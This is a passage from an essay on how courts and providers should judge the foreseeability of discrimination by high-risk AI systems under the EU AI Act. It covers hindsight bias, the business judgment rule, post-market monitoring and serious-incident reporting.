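The warning asked students to imagine how events could have turned out differently, and it made no significant difference.

The experiment had so few students that the real gap between judging before and after could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students also decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found hindsight bias in judges too, although an earlier study by Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi had found judges less susceptible than jurors.

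It is also unclear which group of students was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years. One witness remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years, and another had seen none in ten. A reasonable person could have put the risk above or below 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If so, a provider may underestimate a risk before release, just as a court may overestimate it afterwards.

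A related problem, outcome bias, affects how people judge the decision itself. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Suppose two providers skip the same test of how their tools treat disabled applicants, and only one of the tools turns out to be unfair. Both providers took the same risk, but probably only the one with the unfair tool will have to defend its decision.

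### Borrowing a rule from company law

Company law has long dealt with a similar problem. When shareholders sue directors over a deal that lost money, the court already knows the outcome. Under the business judgment rule, which comes from American law and has spread to many other countries, the court asks whether the directors acted in good faith, in the company's interest and on sufficient information, rather than whether the deal was wise.

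A German legal scholar has proposed using the same logic for Article 9. Authorities and courts would ask two questions about the provider's conduct before release:

- **Did it act in good faith?** A provider that chose its fairness metrics because they gave flattering results would fail. It would have to explain why it chose each metric and how the metrics relate to one another.
- **Did it have enough information?** The court would examine the provider's documentation, and whether what its staff discovered reached the managers who made the decision.

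A judge can answer these questions without estimating how likely a disparity looked three years earlier. The scholar also fears that providers will abandon useful products if they expect courts, judging in hindsight, to rule against them in every case.

The main objection is that the rule would protect providers at the expense of people outside the company. Shareholders can vote for the board and share the profits from successful risks, while a rejected job applicant can do neither. The proposal acknowledges that the business judgment rule was not meant for legal duties towards third parties, but points out that hindsight distorts both kinds of judgement in the same way. That is a good reason to correct the distortion, but a weaker one for making applicants bear any harm that a well-documented process misses.

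The rule could also reward paperwork. For example, the provider of the warehouse tool might hold six risk meetings, keep careful minutes and never think of parents, while a competitor with two engineers finds the problem in an afternoon by adding childcare gaps to test CVs. The first provider would still have the better records. Defenders of the rule could reply that a process that missed such an obvious harm was not well informed, but the judge would first have to decide that the harm was obvious, and hindsight would affect that decision too.

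Even under a generous reading of Article 9, an applicant could still win a case against the employer, because indirect discrimination does not require intent. The employer would then be liable for a harm that the provider had missed in good faith.

### Using only evidence from before release

As a compromise, the court could decide for itself whether the harm was foreseeable, but only on evidence that existed when the provider released the system. That evidence would include published studies and incidents, the purpose statement, the provider's own results and the tests in common use at the time.

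Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment shows that a cut-off date is not enough. The students in the trial heard only evidence from before the flood, apart from the flood itself, and still judged the city more harshly. They had to estimate a probability, which leaves a lot of room for hindsight. A court applying Article 9(2)(a) can ask a narrower question: did a source or a standard test available at release point to this harm? Here is how that might work in three cases:

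| System | Harm | What was available at release | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grading model used in August 2020 | A strong pupil cannot get an A* because nobody at the school had one before | The formula, and the analysts' own list of unusual pupils | Yes |
| A loan tool released in early 2023 that uses a language model to read applicants' letters | Applicants with certain names pay more | No well-known study of language models in lending, but researchers had been swapping names on applications for decades | Yes, because the test was cheap and familiar |
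| A CV-ranking tool released in early 2023 | The tool prefers CVs written by its own language model | Neither a study nor a standard test | No |

As the loan tool shows, the evidence has to include tests that the provider could have run, because otherwise a provider that tested nothing would have the strongest defence.

A claimant who knows what went wrong can still search thousands of old papers for the one that predicted it, which a reasonable provider might never have found. To check whether the provider should have foreseen the harm, the court could give the purpose statement and other documents from the release date to several experts who have not heard about the harm, and ask them to list what could go wrong. If most of them list the harm, the provider should have done so too. Legal scholars have suggested a similar approach for juries, in which the trial is split so that jurors judge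 the precautions before they learn about the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. It should be easier with experts who work from documents, except in cases as famous as the 2020 exam grades.

To help judge whether a provider could have foreseen a harm, a court can rerun the version of the software that was in use at the time. Suppose a court tests a 2023 loan-pricing model in 2029 and finds that swapping the names on applications changes the price. The same test would probably have revealed the problem in 2023. This works only if the provider has kept the old version in working order. Bommasani and colleagues sampled 1,000 applicants for their simulation but got results for only 939, because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years.

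The compromise helps less with Article 9(5). Whether the remaining risk was acceptable depends on how likely and how serious it looked, so the court still has to estimate probabilities. The provider's best protection is a dated record of its estimates and the evidence behind them.

### Why a disparity may draw no complaint

Someone still has to notice the harms that nobody foresaw. In England in 2020, pupils noticed within hours, because they knew which grades their teachers had predicted for their university applications and could see that the model had given them lower ones.

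Borrowers and job applicants can rarely compare their results with other people's. When the warehouse tool ranks 200 people, the recruiter may never open 170 of the applications, and those applicants all get much the same rejection email. A mother who ranked 45th because of a career break does not know her rank and cannot find out that a man with a similar record ranked 20th. She may assume that others were better, and she has even more reason to think so if another employer using the same model also rejects her.

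A provider therefore learns little from a lack of complaints. It can also miss a disparity if it combines data from different positions. Across all the positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the American four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers think the true figures are higher.

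### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, without waiting for complaints (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*). The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the system's risks. Under Article 9(2)(c), the provider must then evaluate any other risks it finds in the data.

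Suppose an employer connects the warehouse tool to a chatbot that shortens every application to ten lines. The summaries often leave out foreign certificates, so people who trained abroad fall in the ranking. The provider did not know about the chatbot when it wrote its catalogue. Through monitoring, it sees that these applicants rank much lower with this employer than with others, and it finds the cause by comparing the original CVs with the summaries. The provider records the harm and the date in its catalogue, warns its other customers and changes the software so that it reads only complete CVs.

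Read literally, Article 9 has a gap here, because point (d) requires measures against risks identified under point (a), and this harm came to light under point (c). But the provider has to repeat the steps regularly, and the next time it does, the harm is a "known" risk under point (a) and the provider clearly has to act on it. The provider also has to consider the harm for any similar product it develops.

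The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, but the Commission has not yet explained what the plan should contain. Under the original Act, a binding template was due by 2 February 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*). The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That is only three months before the duties for hiring, credit and grading systems begin.

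In the meantime, providers can use AESIA's guide to monitoring plans, which Valín (2026) summarises in *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. The guide advises providers to track a set of indicators continuously, set automatic alerts for sudden changes, and test performance and accuracy at regular intervals. An alert for sudden changes will not detect a disparity that has existed since the first day, so the provider should add indicators for each group, such as the share of applicants in the top 30, and calculate them separately for each employer and type of job.

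### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must also report some harms to the authorities under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the four kinds of outcome this duty covers. The relevant one for pricing, hiring and grading is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on this by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In August 2026, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft.

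A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft, providers would have to report only breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale, and mentions examples from recruitment and credit scoring. This limit sensibly spares authorities a report about every disputed rejection. But a provider that does not compare outcomes between groups may sincerely believe it has nothing to report, because it cannot see the scale of a disparity without that comparison.

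Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassification, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour among the draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions. The bank's surcharge for women with career breaks may not look like any of these, so a provider should start from the effect on people's rights instead of using the examples as a checklist.

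Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident, or ten if someone has died. They have two days to report a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A discriminatory hiring tool sold across the EU could fall under the two-day limit. According to Valín, AESIA's guide lets a provider send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

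Lenders that already report incidents under equivalent financial rules need to file a separate AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, and discriminatory interest rates presumably count too. A provider that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model will normally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

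Sources also give different start dates for the reporting duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which matches the postponement of the other high-risk duties. A provider whose system is already in use should get legal advice before relying on the later date.

Reporting deadlines are hard to apply to disparities because there is no single event to report. A gap between women and men that looks like chance in March may look suspicious in June and be convincing by September. The provider's monitoring plan should therefore state how large a gap, based on how many people, will trigger an investigation, and who decides that the tool is the likely cause. Once the provider has reported an incident, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation into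 the causes. It should therefore save a working copy of the model before correcting the scores.
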